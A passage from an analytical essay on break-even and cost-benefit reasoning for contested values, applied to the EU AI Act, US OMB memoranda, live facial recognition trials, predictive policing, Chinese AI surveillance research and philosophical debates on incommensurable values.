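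She may also be unsure how many accusations the rule would prevent. If it prevents 250, preventing each one has to be worth $400,000 to justify the rule. If it prevents 1,000, the figure falls to $100,000. OMB suggested in 2023 that analysts could plot such combinations as a curve, with the combinations that justify the rule on one side and those that do not on the other.

The method also works for probabilities. OMB gives the example of a catastrophe where analysts can estimate the damage but not how much a rule would reduce its probability. If the catastrophe would cost $50 billion and the rule costs $100 million a year, the rule breaks even by cutting the yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points. British officials calculate similar "switching values" and are supposed to explain whether the required value is likely, given past evidence.

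The US Justice Department used this reasoning in 2012, when it issued standards to prevent rape in prisons. It estimated that full compliance would cost about $469 million a year. As Posner and Sunstein recount, regulators relied on a survey in which Americans outside prison said they would pay over $300,000 to eliminate one case of prison rape. At $300,000 a case, the standards would break even if they prevented about 1,560 cases a year. The department estimated that more than 200,000 people in custody were sexually abused in 2008, so a reduction of less than 1% would be enough.

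The verdict hardly depends on the survey figure. If preventing each case were worth only $100,000, the standards would have to prevent about 4,700 cases a year, which is still only a little over 2% of the total. This is fortunate because the figure, like Sam's $1,000 for dolphins, reflects only what other people would pay and leaves out the harm to the victims. Asking prisoners what they would pay would not be much better, since most have very little money.

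In 2010 the department had faced a similar problem with its wheelchair access standards. Some required more space in public toilets, so that people could move more easily from a wheelchair to the seat. The priced benefits were smaller than the costs, but the department had not priced independence or the avoidance of humiliation. It calculated that total benefits would match the costs if users valued the unpriced benefits at only about 5 cents a visit for one design of toilet room, and about $2.20 for another.

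The regulators also considered the value of better access to people without disabilities. Posner and Sunstein report that the benefits would exceed the costs if the average American without a disability would pay a very small amount for it. The amount could be small because so many people would share the shortfall. For example, $30 million shared among 300 million people is 10 cents each. This calculation counts people's moral concern for others, which many economists would leave out.

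### When people disagree about the sign

The prison and wheelchair cases were easy in one respect, because nobody thought rape or humiliation was a benefit. In a break-even analysis, the analyst normally works out how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost, having already decided that it is a benefit. With a contested good, people disagree about whether it is a benefit at all.

If everyone agrees that preventing a false accusation is worth $100,000, the 500 accusations the shop rule prevents add $50 million to its benefits, but it is still $50 million short of breaking even. The rule also lets people make 200 million visits a year without being recognised, so it breaks even if anonymity is worth 25 cents a visit. Ben values it at 50 cents, and a second assessor at only 10 cents. A third thinks that people behave better and feel safer when someone can identify them, so she counts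 anonymity as a cost of 10 cents a visit.

| Value of an unrecognised visit | Entry for anonymity | Rule's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| +50 cents | +$100 million | +$50 million |
| +10 cents | +$20 million | −$30 million |
| −10 cents | −$20 million | −$70 million |

The break-even figure lets the second and third assessors reject the rule without settling their disagreement about whether anonymity is good, because both value it at less than 25 cents. Ben can't use the figure to settle his disagreement with the third assessor, however, because the calculation doesn't show whether being identified in a shop is a harm.

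Break-even analysis also assumes that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Someone who thinks customers have a right to refuse a face scan will not care whether anonymity is worth 25 cents or 26. The analyst also still chooses which unpriced effects to include in the calculation. OMB warned in 2023 that break-even results can give a false impression of certainty, which seems especially likely when one side of the comparison has no estimated value.

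### Weighing, listing and removing uses of AI

Officials have weighed contested uses of AI against alternatives, listed the effects of such uses without pricing them, or excluded uses from the assessment because the law forbids them. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, involves all three approaches.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission compared options ranging from voluntary labels to legal duties for every AI system. It preferred to put legal duties mainly on high-risk systems and leave the rest to voluntary codes. It estimated that making a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 comply would cost its supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Protecting fundamental rights was a main purpose of the law, but the Commission described that benefit mostly in words.

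A break-even calculation would have helped readers connect the two. Suppose a system costs its supplier €14,500 in compliance and verification, the top of both ranges, and makes decisions about 10,000 people. Leaving aside the users' own costs, the duties are justified if they are worth at least €1.45 per person. That seems a small amount for a system that decides who gets a job or a loan. But the calculation works only because most people agree that a discriminatory hiring system is bad. If the system identifies faces for the police, some people will think that restricting it makes them worse off.

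Legislators banned certain uses of AI outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. For example, nobody may use AI to build a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, or to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile. A company is not exempt from these bans even if it shows that a prohibited use would save a lot of money.

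The Act also bans some AI persuasion, though the ban still depends on a disputed judgement. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that told Fay only true facts about slaughterhouses would probably be legal. Its opponents would have to show that giving up meat had harmed her, which its supporters would dispute.

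The best-known prohibition bars police from using live face recognition in public places. Police may still use it to search for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to find missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

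If European police ran the Kansas City watch list on their own buses, they could look for a missing child but could not scan every rider for people wanted for minor thefts. Legislators decided in advance which purposes can justify live scanning. Even for those purposes, police must weigh how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and what using it would do to the rights and freedoms of everyone affected. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, so a search that is prohibited live may be allowed, subject to regulation, after a short delay.

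For many high-risk systems, public bodies must write a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm those people might suffer, who will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. They then notify the authority that supervises the market. The form has no entry for benefits and no pass mark, so two councils could list the same harms and make opposite decisions. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as policing and hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

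US federal agencies also have to list the benefits of some AI uses. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, OMB defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Face matching that leads federal police to a suspect would normally qualify. OMB gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its expected benefit, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties in writing. Someone at the agency must then accept the risk. An agency that doesn't comply and has no waiver must stop using the system.

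The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced, had included a rule for combining the entries. Agencies could not use an AI system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Even under this rule, two officials who disagreed about surveillance could reach opposite verdicts on the same face-matching system. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so neither would have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

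| Treatment | Example | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Priced savings from crime against the price of cameras | A larger figure on either side |
| Listing without a price | EU fundamental-rights assessments | The judgement of the official in charge |
| Removing by law | The EU ban on indiscriminate face scraping | A new law or a court ruling |

Banning a use protects a minority better than listing does, because no official can trade the protection away to meet a target. But nobody has to reconsider the ban if the facts change. If scanners became perfectly accurate, an official weighing their effects would have to revise her figures, while a ban would stay the same until legislators acted. People who worry about misidentification therefore have a reason to prefer weighing, though Ben does not.

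### Do officials ignore what they cannot price?

Critics have long complained that officials ignore unpriced values in practice. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* describe a case in which officials "essentially ignored" benefits they could not express in money. The group also objected to OMB's draft instruction that agencies not use unquantified effects as "trump cards", especially when the measured net benefits overwhelmingly favour one option. It feared that agencies would have to show a net benefit in dollars before they could consider unquantified effects.

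Silverman argues that the lack of prices for some values favours industry. A company can price the equipment it needs to comply with a rule because that equipment is for sale, while most of the benefits of regulation are not. He also thinks OMB's 2023 line between values with and without a price was incoherent. OMB was willing to price clean air, the preservation of nature and the risk of death, none of which people buy directly, but refused to fully price dignity. It is not obvious why a survey could be used to value the risk of dying but not humiliation.

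The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on fish that power plants suck into their cooling systems provide some evidence for the complaint. Posner and Sunstein explain that the agency made these rules far less strict than it could have, partly because protecting the fish brought people only small benefits by the usual measures. Critics argued that many Americans would pay something to protect fish they would never catch or eat, and that the total would justify much stricter rules.

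The usual reply is that without prices, no one can say how strict a rule should be. US regulators once required companies to disclose whether their products contained minerals that finance atrocities, at a cost of about $5 billion. Posner and Sunstein ask what the regulators should have done if a slightly more effective version had cost $50 billion. Saying that atrocities are beyond price does not settle this, because it would also justify spending $500 billion. The same reasoning applies to OMB's warning about trump cards. If an official could always win by invoking dignity, she would have no reason to choose a cheap way of protecting it.

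Officials sometimes act on values they have not priced. When the US Department of Transportation made a rule on what drivers can see behind them, it cited parents' wish to protect their children from reversing cars but put no dollar figure on it. The wheelchair standards are another example. But in both cases officials wanted to go ahead and used the unpriced value to make up for a shortfall in the priced benefits. An official who wanted to install cameras would have less reason to look for an unpriced cost.

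Other critics worry that unpriced effects get too much attention. The economist Kenkel, commenting on the 2023 draft, objected that its treatment of these effects departed from standard cost-benefit analysis, which he sees as a tool for judging whether a rule fixes a market failure and makes the economy more efficient. In his view, an analysis that gives dignity a large role no longer measures efficiency. That is a fair point about what to call the result, but it doesn't give decision-makers a reason to disregard dignity.

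Ignoring effects that have no price can favour industry or hurt it, depending on which effects do have prices. OMB pointed out in 2023 that some costs of regulation are also hard to price, such as the innovations that companies abandon because a permit is too difficult to get. The priced effects of the shop rule are mostly costs, so an official who ignores everything else will reject it and the scanners will stay. With a licensing rule for AI developers, she might leave out both the abuses that the licences prevent and the useful products that nobody builds. For police cameras, the effects on crime are usually the ones with ready-made prices.

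## What has been measured in the costs and benefits of surveillance and policing?

Researchers have spent decades estimating what a robbery costs society, and officials can look up the results. Far fewer have tried to estimate what policing costs the people whom officers stop, search and watch. Ponomarenko and Friedman (2017), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Public Safety*, reviewed the mostly American research and found many studies of whether a tactic reduced crime, and several that put a price on the reduction. Almost none put a price on humiliation, lost privacy or distrust of the police. Nobody knew how large these costs were, but they were clearly above zero, so leaving them out biased the results in favour of frequent stops and searches.

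### What crime costs and what police officers are worth

Researchers estimate the cost of crime in several ways. They can add up victims' medical bills, lost wages and stolen property, then use jury awards to estimate pain and suffering. This misses the harm to relatives and neighbours. They can also ask people what they would pay to reduce the risk of a crime such as assault, which captures more of that harm and usually gives much higher figures. A third method compares house prices in safe and dangerous areas, but dangerous areas often have worse schools too, which may also lower prices, and poor families can't pay much for safety.

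By these measures, extra police officers look like a good investment. Ponomarenko and Friedman cite Evans and Owens, who found that spending $4.4 billion on more officers across the United States produced a net benefit of $2.9 billion to $3.4 billion. Ariel and colleagues found that policing crime hot spots could return up to $26 for every dollar spent. But Evans and Owens weighed the value of prevented crime only against the cost of the officers. If the extra officers also caused distress and distrust valued at $3 billion, nearly all of the net benefit would disappear.

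Miller and colleagues came closer to a full account in their 1998 study of roadside checks for drunk drivers. They counted about $1 of lost time per vehicle and found a net benefit of $46 per stop. They did not price the indignity of being stopped, which would have to cost each driver $46 to cancel the benefit. A cost that high seems unlikely for someone whom police stop once a year at a checkpoint that stops everybody, but it is more plausible for someone who believes that police keep stopping him because of his race.

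### Benefits without costs

Fackler, Henrichson and colleagues, in *Closing the Gap*, call the usual approach a "benefit-only" perspective. They looked at the programmes that a research institute in Washington state had done cost-benefit analyses of. Only 4 of the 49 programmes for adults and none of the 30 for young people concerned policing. When analysts study policing, they often count only the police budget as a cost.

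Fackler and colleagues would add the costs of trials and prisons, and the time and dignity that innocent people lose when police stop them. In New York in 2013, about 90% of the 191,558 people whom police stopped and questioned or searched were innocent. They would also count the income and stability that families lose when someone goes to prison, and the distress of people who never meet the police but come to fear them. If that fear makes residents less willing to help with investigations, it also makes policing less effective.

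Prison may increase crime. Fackler and colleagues cite research in which detention before trial was associated with a 30% increase in felonies 18 months after the hearing. They imagine a device that perfectly detects illegal drugs in cars. If police jailed everyone found with drugs, and jail made those people more likely to offend later, a city using the device could end up with more crime despite its accuracy.

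They are less sure whether to count the losses of guilty people. One argument for leaving these out is that a criminal knew the risk of punishment and decided that the crime was worth it, so his expected loss is already balanced by his expected gain. The economist Mark Cohen counts the work that society loses when an offender is in prison, but not the offender's loss of liberty. Whether to count that loss is again the question of the thief's standing, and more accurate measurements of the effects of prison would not settle it.

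The result also depends on whose budget the analyst considers. A police chief pays for cameras but not for prison cells, so cameras that lead to more imprisonment can look cheap to him. Fackler and colleagues think only society's perspective is valid, though "society" could mean a neighbourhood or a country. Ponomarenko and Friedman suggest showing the totals with and without the effects on outsiders.

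Existing research, which has been criticized for counting only benefits, also misses some of them. Ponomarenko and Friedman point out that better street lighting can make people less afraid and more willing to go out even if crime stays the same. Much of what Ana wants from the cameras at her bus stop is this kind of benefit.

### The case for efficient surveillance

In *Smart Surveillance*, the legal scholar Simmons thinks better accounting would often favour new technology. He objects to the common assumption that people can have more security only by giving up privacy. A metal detector, for example, can find a gun as reliably as a pat-down and is much less intrusive. Software that alerts an investigator only when a suspect emails an image of child abuse reveals far less than reading all the suspect's messages would.

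American courts have tended to respond to new technology by trying to restore an older balance between privacy and police power. For example, they required a warrant when police began using thermal imagers to detect the lamps of indoor marijuana growers. Simmons objects that nobody has shown the older balance was right. He wants courts to measure how intrusive each method is and how often it succeeds, then compare it with the alternatives.

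He also thinks a low price should count in favour of surveillance, while many judges and legislators fear that cheap surveillance lets police watch everybody. He replies that a cost-benefit test would require the government to show what it gains from watching so many people. Spreading surveillance more widely could also be fairer, because poor people and people of colour now bear most of it.

This case is strongest when the new tool replaces something worse. A metal detector replaces a pat-down, but face-scanning vans mostly add to existing policing, since officers did not previously stop three million Londoners a year to check their names. The vans also don't automatically spread the burden evenly, because police choose where to park them.

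### Number-plate readers and predictive software

Police have used automatic number-plate readers for much longer than live facial recognition, and the research shows that even their benefits can be hard to measure. The readers check passing cars against lists, such as those of stolen vehicles. Ponomarenko and Friedman found two early trials. In one, officers recovered many more stolen cars, but neither trial showed a fall in car theft.

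The readers may still deter thieves. One of the trials lasted only 30 days, and officers got 10 alerts related to car theft. A trial can also miss deterrence if it extends to districts without readers. Suppose police put readers in half of a city's districts, and thieves hear about them but don't know which half. If thefts fall from 100 to 80 in every district, the researchers will see no difference between the two halves, even though the readers prevented a fifth of all thefts.

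Randomised trials are also hard to run because police chiefs are reluctant to leave some dangerous neighbourhoods without a tool that might help. When the technology is introduced gradually, researchers can instead compare districts that already have it with districts still waiting for it. But police often start where crime is worst, so the two groups of districts may have differed from the beginning.

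Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Fackler and colleagues complained that people were debating it without concrete data on benefits or costs. Simmons hopes the software will make investigations cheaper, more accurate and less biased, but he warns against tainted data. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug deals a month, and police catch 20 in the first and 10 in the second because they patrol the first more. Software trained on those arrests will estimate that the first district has twice as much drug dealing. If police then send more officers there, they will make more arrests, and the prediction will seem correct.

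### Arrests and errors in live facial recognition

Police have recently published far more figures on live facial recognition, though most concern arrests and false alerts. The figures for London's Metropolitan Police come from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describe the force's later test of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) covers Western Australia, and Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026) covers the force that polices Britain's railways.

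| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 | About 3,100 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Almost 500,000 | 173 | 1 | About 2,900 |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | 9 | About 11,300 |
| British Transport Police, London | Over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | No arrests |

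More than a quarter of the London arrests involved people suspected of violence against women and girls, and catching a rapist early could prevent terrible harm. But the number of arrests doesn't measure the benefit, because officers might have found some of those arrested anyway, perhaps only a week later. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts were already looking for 549 of the 962 people, and the force itself for 347.

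In Western Australia, police and civil liberties campaigners disagree about the error rate of facial recognition. Police divided the nine false alerts by all the faces scanned and got 0.00065%, the chance that someone walking past triggers a false alert. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides them by the 292 alerts and gets 3.08%, the chance that an alert is wrong. A cost-benefit analyst doesn't have to choose between the rates, because the harm from nine mistaken stops is the same under both. In London, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South West Londoner.

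To measure how many wanted people live facial recognition cameras miss, University of Cambridge researchers paid actors to walk past cameras belonging to Essex Police, a force east of London. The cameras recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software from the same supplier and found that it recognised 89%. Using the second rate instead of the first could raise the estimated benefit by about three-quarters, because the cameras would recognise 890 of every 1,000 wanted people who walked past rather than 507.

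The laboratory also found that a larger watchlist produced more false matches. The software falsely matched about one face in 57,000 with 1,800 people on the list, and about one in 5,700 with 18,000. If three million faces were scanned, those rates would produce about 53 and 526 false alerts, respectively.

Errors may also affect some racial groups more than others. Eight of London's ten false alerts concerned Black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time if half of the people who could have triggered a false alert were Black, but only about 0.2% of the time if 30% were. Whether the imbalance is significant therefore depends on the racial makeup of the people who walked past the cameras, and perhaps of those on the watchlist.

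In Essex, the disputed difference was in correct alerts. The Cambridge researchers found that the cameras were more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than others. Essex Police paused its use of the cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems, and Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* described them as more likely to "target" Black people. In the laboratory's test, 94% of Black men and 86% of white men were recognised, but no differences between groups were statistically significant.

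Suppose those percentages are exact and 100 wanted men from each group walk past. Eight more white suspects than Black suspects would get away, and two assessors could count that difference as different harms. One would say the harm is the missed arrests, and that the solution is to catch those eight men too. The other would say it is unjust for police technology to expose Black suspects to arrest more than white ones, even if every arrest is correct.

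There is little good evidence yet on whether the cameras reduce crime. In Croydon, crime was 10.5% lower during the pilot than in the same months a year earlier, but without a comparison area, nobody can tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway. Statewatch notes that the force had not released its full evaluation. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the Cambridge research found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments in Essex. Occasional visits by a van might well be too brief to change local crime figures, even if the cameras help catch individual offenders.

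### The price of being watched

The main cost of these systems falls on millions of people who never trigger an alert. If an average Londoner would pay 10 cents to avoid one scan, the London deployments have a privacy cost of about $310 per arrest. Winegar and Sunstein's respondents demanded 16 times as much to give up their data privacy as they would pay to protect it. If the same ratio held for face scans, which is uncertain, the cost would be nearly $5,000 per arrest. That might be worth paying to catch a rapist but not someone who missed a court date.

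This gap matters more because of how analysts price crime. Jury awards are meant to compensate victims, so they are closer to willingness to accept than to willingness to pay. An analyst who values assaults by jury awards and privacy by what people would pay for it is using a more generous measure for assaults than for privacy. Even if she used the same measure for both, she would have to choose which one.

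Observing what people buy has the same problem. Ponomarenko and Friedman mention travellers who pay for faster and less intrusive airport security. An analyst can learn something from these payments about the value of time and privacy, but nothing about how people who can't afford the fee value them. Surveys can include those people, but the answers depend on who is asked. Someone who never expects police to stop him will answer from his general views about policing, while someone they stop every month will also consider his own journeys.

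People's answers also depend on the purpose of the surveillance. Americans surveyed by Merola and colleagues were more tolerant of using number-plate readers to catch car thieves than to collect unpaid parking fines. An analyst therefore can't use the same price per scan for every purpose. If a city buys readers to find stolen cars and later uses them to collect fines, the privacy cost rises even though the readers record the same data.

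Simmons argues that the loss of privacy could be close to zero if police use "binary" searches, which reveal only whether someone is breaking the law. Western Australia's police say their system pixelates the faces of people who are not on the list and deletes the images immediately, so officers should learn nothing about Ben as he walks past. But the alerts covered more than lawbreaking. Fewer than half of the 283 correct alerts led to an arrest, and police also used alerts to approach 146 registered sex offenders and to find 10 people for welfare checks. Many people will be glad that police checked on the sex offenders, but the search was no longer binary in Simmons's sense. Ben also has to trust the police to delete his image.

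How much a misidentification by the cameras harms someone depends heavily on what officers do next. Of the ten people in London's false alerts, officers left four alone and spoke to the others for under five minutes. In an earlier case, in February 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court and lost, as the force announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The court ruled on whether the force was acting lawfully, not on how much the stop harmed Thompson.

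A bad stop can also make witnesses less willing to talk to the police. Nobody has put a reliable price on this loss of trust. Ponomarenko and Friedman suggest surveying people after real encounters, for example by comparing drivers fined by post after a camera catches them with drivers stopped by an officer. This would help separate resentment of the fine from resentment of the stop. Researchers could also ask residents about the police before and after live facial recognition vans arrive, and ask the same questions in areas without vans.

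### Surveillance and protest in China

Critics of surveillance often worry about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities, such as protesting, because they fear being watched. The best evidence here on surveillance and protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control its population.

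They collected reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They picked out the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. This let them compare prefectures, the administrative areas below China's provinces, quarter by quarter.

Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a common unit of how much something varies) higher, its agencies' purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that officials were mainly reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, and after buying AI they hired fewer police and gave a larger share of new recruits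 desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Places with more unrest bought more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, weather conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether unrest would break out locally. Officials can't control the weather, so the researchers could compare how much unrest broke out under similar conditions in prefectures with different amounts of AI.

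In prefectures where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where agencies had bought both AI and cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, perhaps because people still had to recognise the faces in the footage.

Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no similar effect, so the result does not seem to come from having a modern local government. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion did not explain it either. But the evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. The simplest estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, though estimates with more controls reach it. Officials also chose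 where to buy AI, and they may have adopted other forms of repression at the same time. It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from people being afraid to protest and how much from police finding organisers beforehand.

The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers, such as shops. Companies with these contracts were more likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues concluded that AI innovation and autocracy can strengthen each other, though they do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

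Two assessors could accept all of these findings and still enter them differently:

| Measured effect | Assessor who values public order | Assessor who values freedom to protest |
|---|---|---|
| Less unrest | Benefit | Harm |
| Fewer police hired | Saving | Saving |
| More commercial software | Benefit | Benefit |
| More exports of surveillance AI | Benefit | Harm if the buyers are repressive |

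Suppose the AI prevents 25 protests and leads to commercial software worth 10 units. If the first assessor enters each prevented protest as +1 and the second enters it as −1, their totals are +35 and −15, leaving aside police wages and exports. A larger study might show that the AI prevented 40 protests, but this would move the totals further apart, to +50 and −30.

More detail about the unrest might bring the two assessors closer. The researchers' count includes demonstrations, hunger strikes, demands for material aid and threats to boycott. If some episodes were riots in which people died, the second assessor might count preventing those as a benefit. The first might also change her mind about some peaceful protests. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what local officials are hiding. If so, suppressing every complaint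 about a corrupt mayor may keep him in office. But the assessors would probably still disagree about a peaceful demonstration for new leaders, which the first sees as a threat to order and the second as people using a right.

### What a better trial could settle

Police could test live facial recognition more easily than many other tactics because they already move the vans around. They could list suitable places and times, randomly choose which ones get a van, and compare crime and arrests across the whole list. Recording which wanted people are arrested over a year would show how many of them the police would have caught without the vans. Police could also have actors walk past the cameras to measure misses and false alerts by sex and ethnicity, and count pedestrians to see whether people avoid the vans.

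Such a trial might end some arguments. Statewatch, which is critical of the technology, concedes that objections based on biased errors will become less convincing as accuracy improves. But *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous even when fully accurate. That dispute is partly about control, so a trial of the cameras' accuracy can't settle it.

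A successful trial could also create a new dispute. Simmons expects facial recognition and software that recognises crimes to let police catch nearly everyone who commits certain offences. He thinks this is desirable in theory, but worries about it in countries that make too many things illegal. Most people would welcome such enforcement for assault. If police used the technology to fine everyone who crossed an empty road against the lights, evaluators could count the fines exactly, but people would still disagree about whether each one was a benefit.

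## Can disputed values be put on one scale, and do rights limit the total?

Even after a perfect trial, the city would still have to compare prevented assaults with lost anonymity. An economist would usually convert both into dollars and subtract. Value pluralists think this can go wrong, and their argument has three steps:

1. There are several basic values. Privacy is not just a kind of safety, and neither is merely a way of getting pleasure.
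2. Some of these values have no common unit.
3. A total in a single unit can therefore misstate the choice.

The first step is to reject Jeremy Bentham's view that everything valuable is an amount of pleasure. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that most philosophers find such views implausible.

The fact that two values differ does not show that they lack a common scale, because different things can share one. The ancient Pythagoreans learned that no ratio of whole numbers relates a square's diagonal to its side, but mathematicians later put both lengths on the scale of real numbers. Pluralists therefore need a further reason to think that nobody could do the same for privacy and safety. One reason is that people care about things in different ways. If dollars measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, losing the child would differ from missing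 the holiday only in degree.

Chang thinks that if the second step is right, cost-benefit analysis cannot value everything accurately. Aristotle denied that money measures all values, but he hinted that it might work well enough for practical purposes. How misleading a net total is depends partly on the size of the benefits and costs behind it. Suppose one camera scheme brings $500,000 of safety and costs $480,000 in lost privacy, while a smaller scheme brings $30,000 and costs $10,000. Both have a net benefit of $20,000. If privacy is worth 10% more than the analyst estimated, the first scheme has a net cost of $28,000 and the second still has a net benefit of $19,000.

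Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, but they can sometimes still be ranked. Most people can say that losing a hand is worse than missing dessert, without saying how many times worse. Two options are incomparable only if no ranking of them is correct, not even a tie. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the two words interchangeably, but Chang distinguishes them. She adds that options are comparable or incomparable only in a particular respect. Two policing plans might be incomparable in their overall value to the city even though one clearly prevents more assaults.

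### One more prevented assault

Raz argued for incomparability using a choice between a career in law and one in music. The same argument works for the cameras. Suppose a councillor, Grace, has to choose between no cameras and cameras that prevent 200 assaults a year but end anonymity on the buses. She knows all the facts, and neither plan seems better to her.

Perhaps the plans are exactly equal. In that case, a slightly better version of the cameras, which prevents 201 assaults, should beat having no cameras, just as one extra coin tips a balanced scale. But Grace doesn't think that one more prevented assault settles the matter. The small-improvement argument therefore runs as follows:

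1. The cameras are neither better nor worse than no cameras.
2. The improved cameras are better than the original ones.
3. The improved cameras are not better than no cameras.
4. So the original cameras and no cameras are not equally good either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several ways to resist the conclusion that the plans are incomparable. One is to say that either one plan is better or the two are equal, but Grace can't tell which. This is hard to rule out, though it is less convincing if she has all the facts and has thought about them for months.

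Another reply is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the cameras are better. John Broome defends this view with a principle about comparisons, to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples. A simpler argument is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

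Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, suggests instead that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but they don't seem exactly equal either. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one small step in the series can't make two artists incomparable, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. The same reasoning applies to cameras that prevent 200 assaults, then 199, and so on down to none. Critics doubt the assumption about small steps, since many of them can add up to a real change.

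These explanations all imply that more accurate crime figures may not help Grace, and that matters more to her than the explanations themselves. She might think the cameras clearly worthwhile if they prevented over 1,000 assaults a year, and clearly not worthwhile if they prevented fewer than 50. A break-even analysis normally gives a single number, but hers would give a range from 50 to 1,000. Learning that the cameras prevent 220 assaults a year rather than 200 would not help her decide.

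A council that feels free to choose either plan also risks leaving the city worse off through a series of choices that each seem acceptable. Suppose it starts with no cameras and later installs cameras that prevent only 190 assaults, which it considers neither better nor worse. It then removes them but lets the bus company keep records of everyone's journeys, which again seems neither better nor worse than the cameras. The city now has no cameras, as it did at the start, but less privacy. Broome answers that choosing a plan commits the council to rejecting inferior versions of the alternative, unless it is willing to disown its earlier choice. Chang thinks people can create a reason to stick with one option by committing to it. Either answer would help a council that remembers its past decisions, but a newly elected council might readily disown them.

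### Does every choice set a price?

Economists often reply that a decision implies a price even when nobody states one. Suppose the cameras are free and would prevent 200 assaults, each costing society $20,000, among 100,000 riders. If the council rejects them to keep those riders anonymous, it gives up $4 million in benefits and acts as if anonymity were worth at least $40 a rider.

This dispute is old. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), Steven Kelman argued against using the method in health, safety and environmental regulation. He concluded that some acts are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and that governments should not support efforts to put dollar values on things that nobody trades. He also thought regulators were already paying enough attention to cost-benefit analysis.

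The magazine *Regulation* published several replies. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong objected that Kelman treated a claim of right as the end of an argument. Cleaner air that lets one asthmatic stay in a city but puts 1,000 people out of work poses a different moral choice from cleaner air that lets 1,000 asthmatics stay but puts one person out of work. Someone who asks only whether air or work matters more will miss the difference. DeLong also thought it silly to say that money contaminates whatever people specially value, since he might treasure a relative and still phone less often when calls are expensive.

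The economist Robert Solow, replying in the same issue, suggested that Kelman read "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice". The cost of a good thing is the other good thing society gives up to get it. When a hospital chooses between more beds and more preventive treatment, it trades lives against lives, and dollars are just a convenient way to keep track. Hansson similarly argues that the analysis only exposes "impossible" comparisons that already exist. Even if analysts stopped using money, officials would still have to compare deaths with diseases and with the loss of a species.

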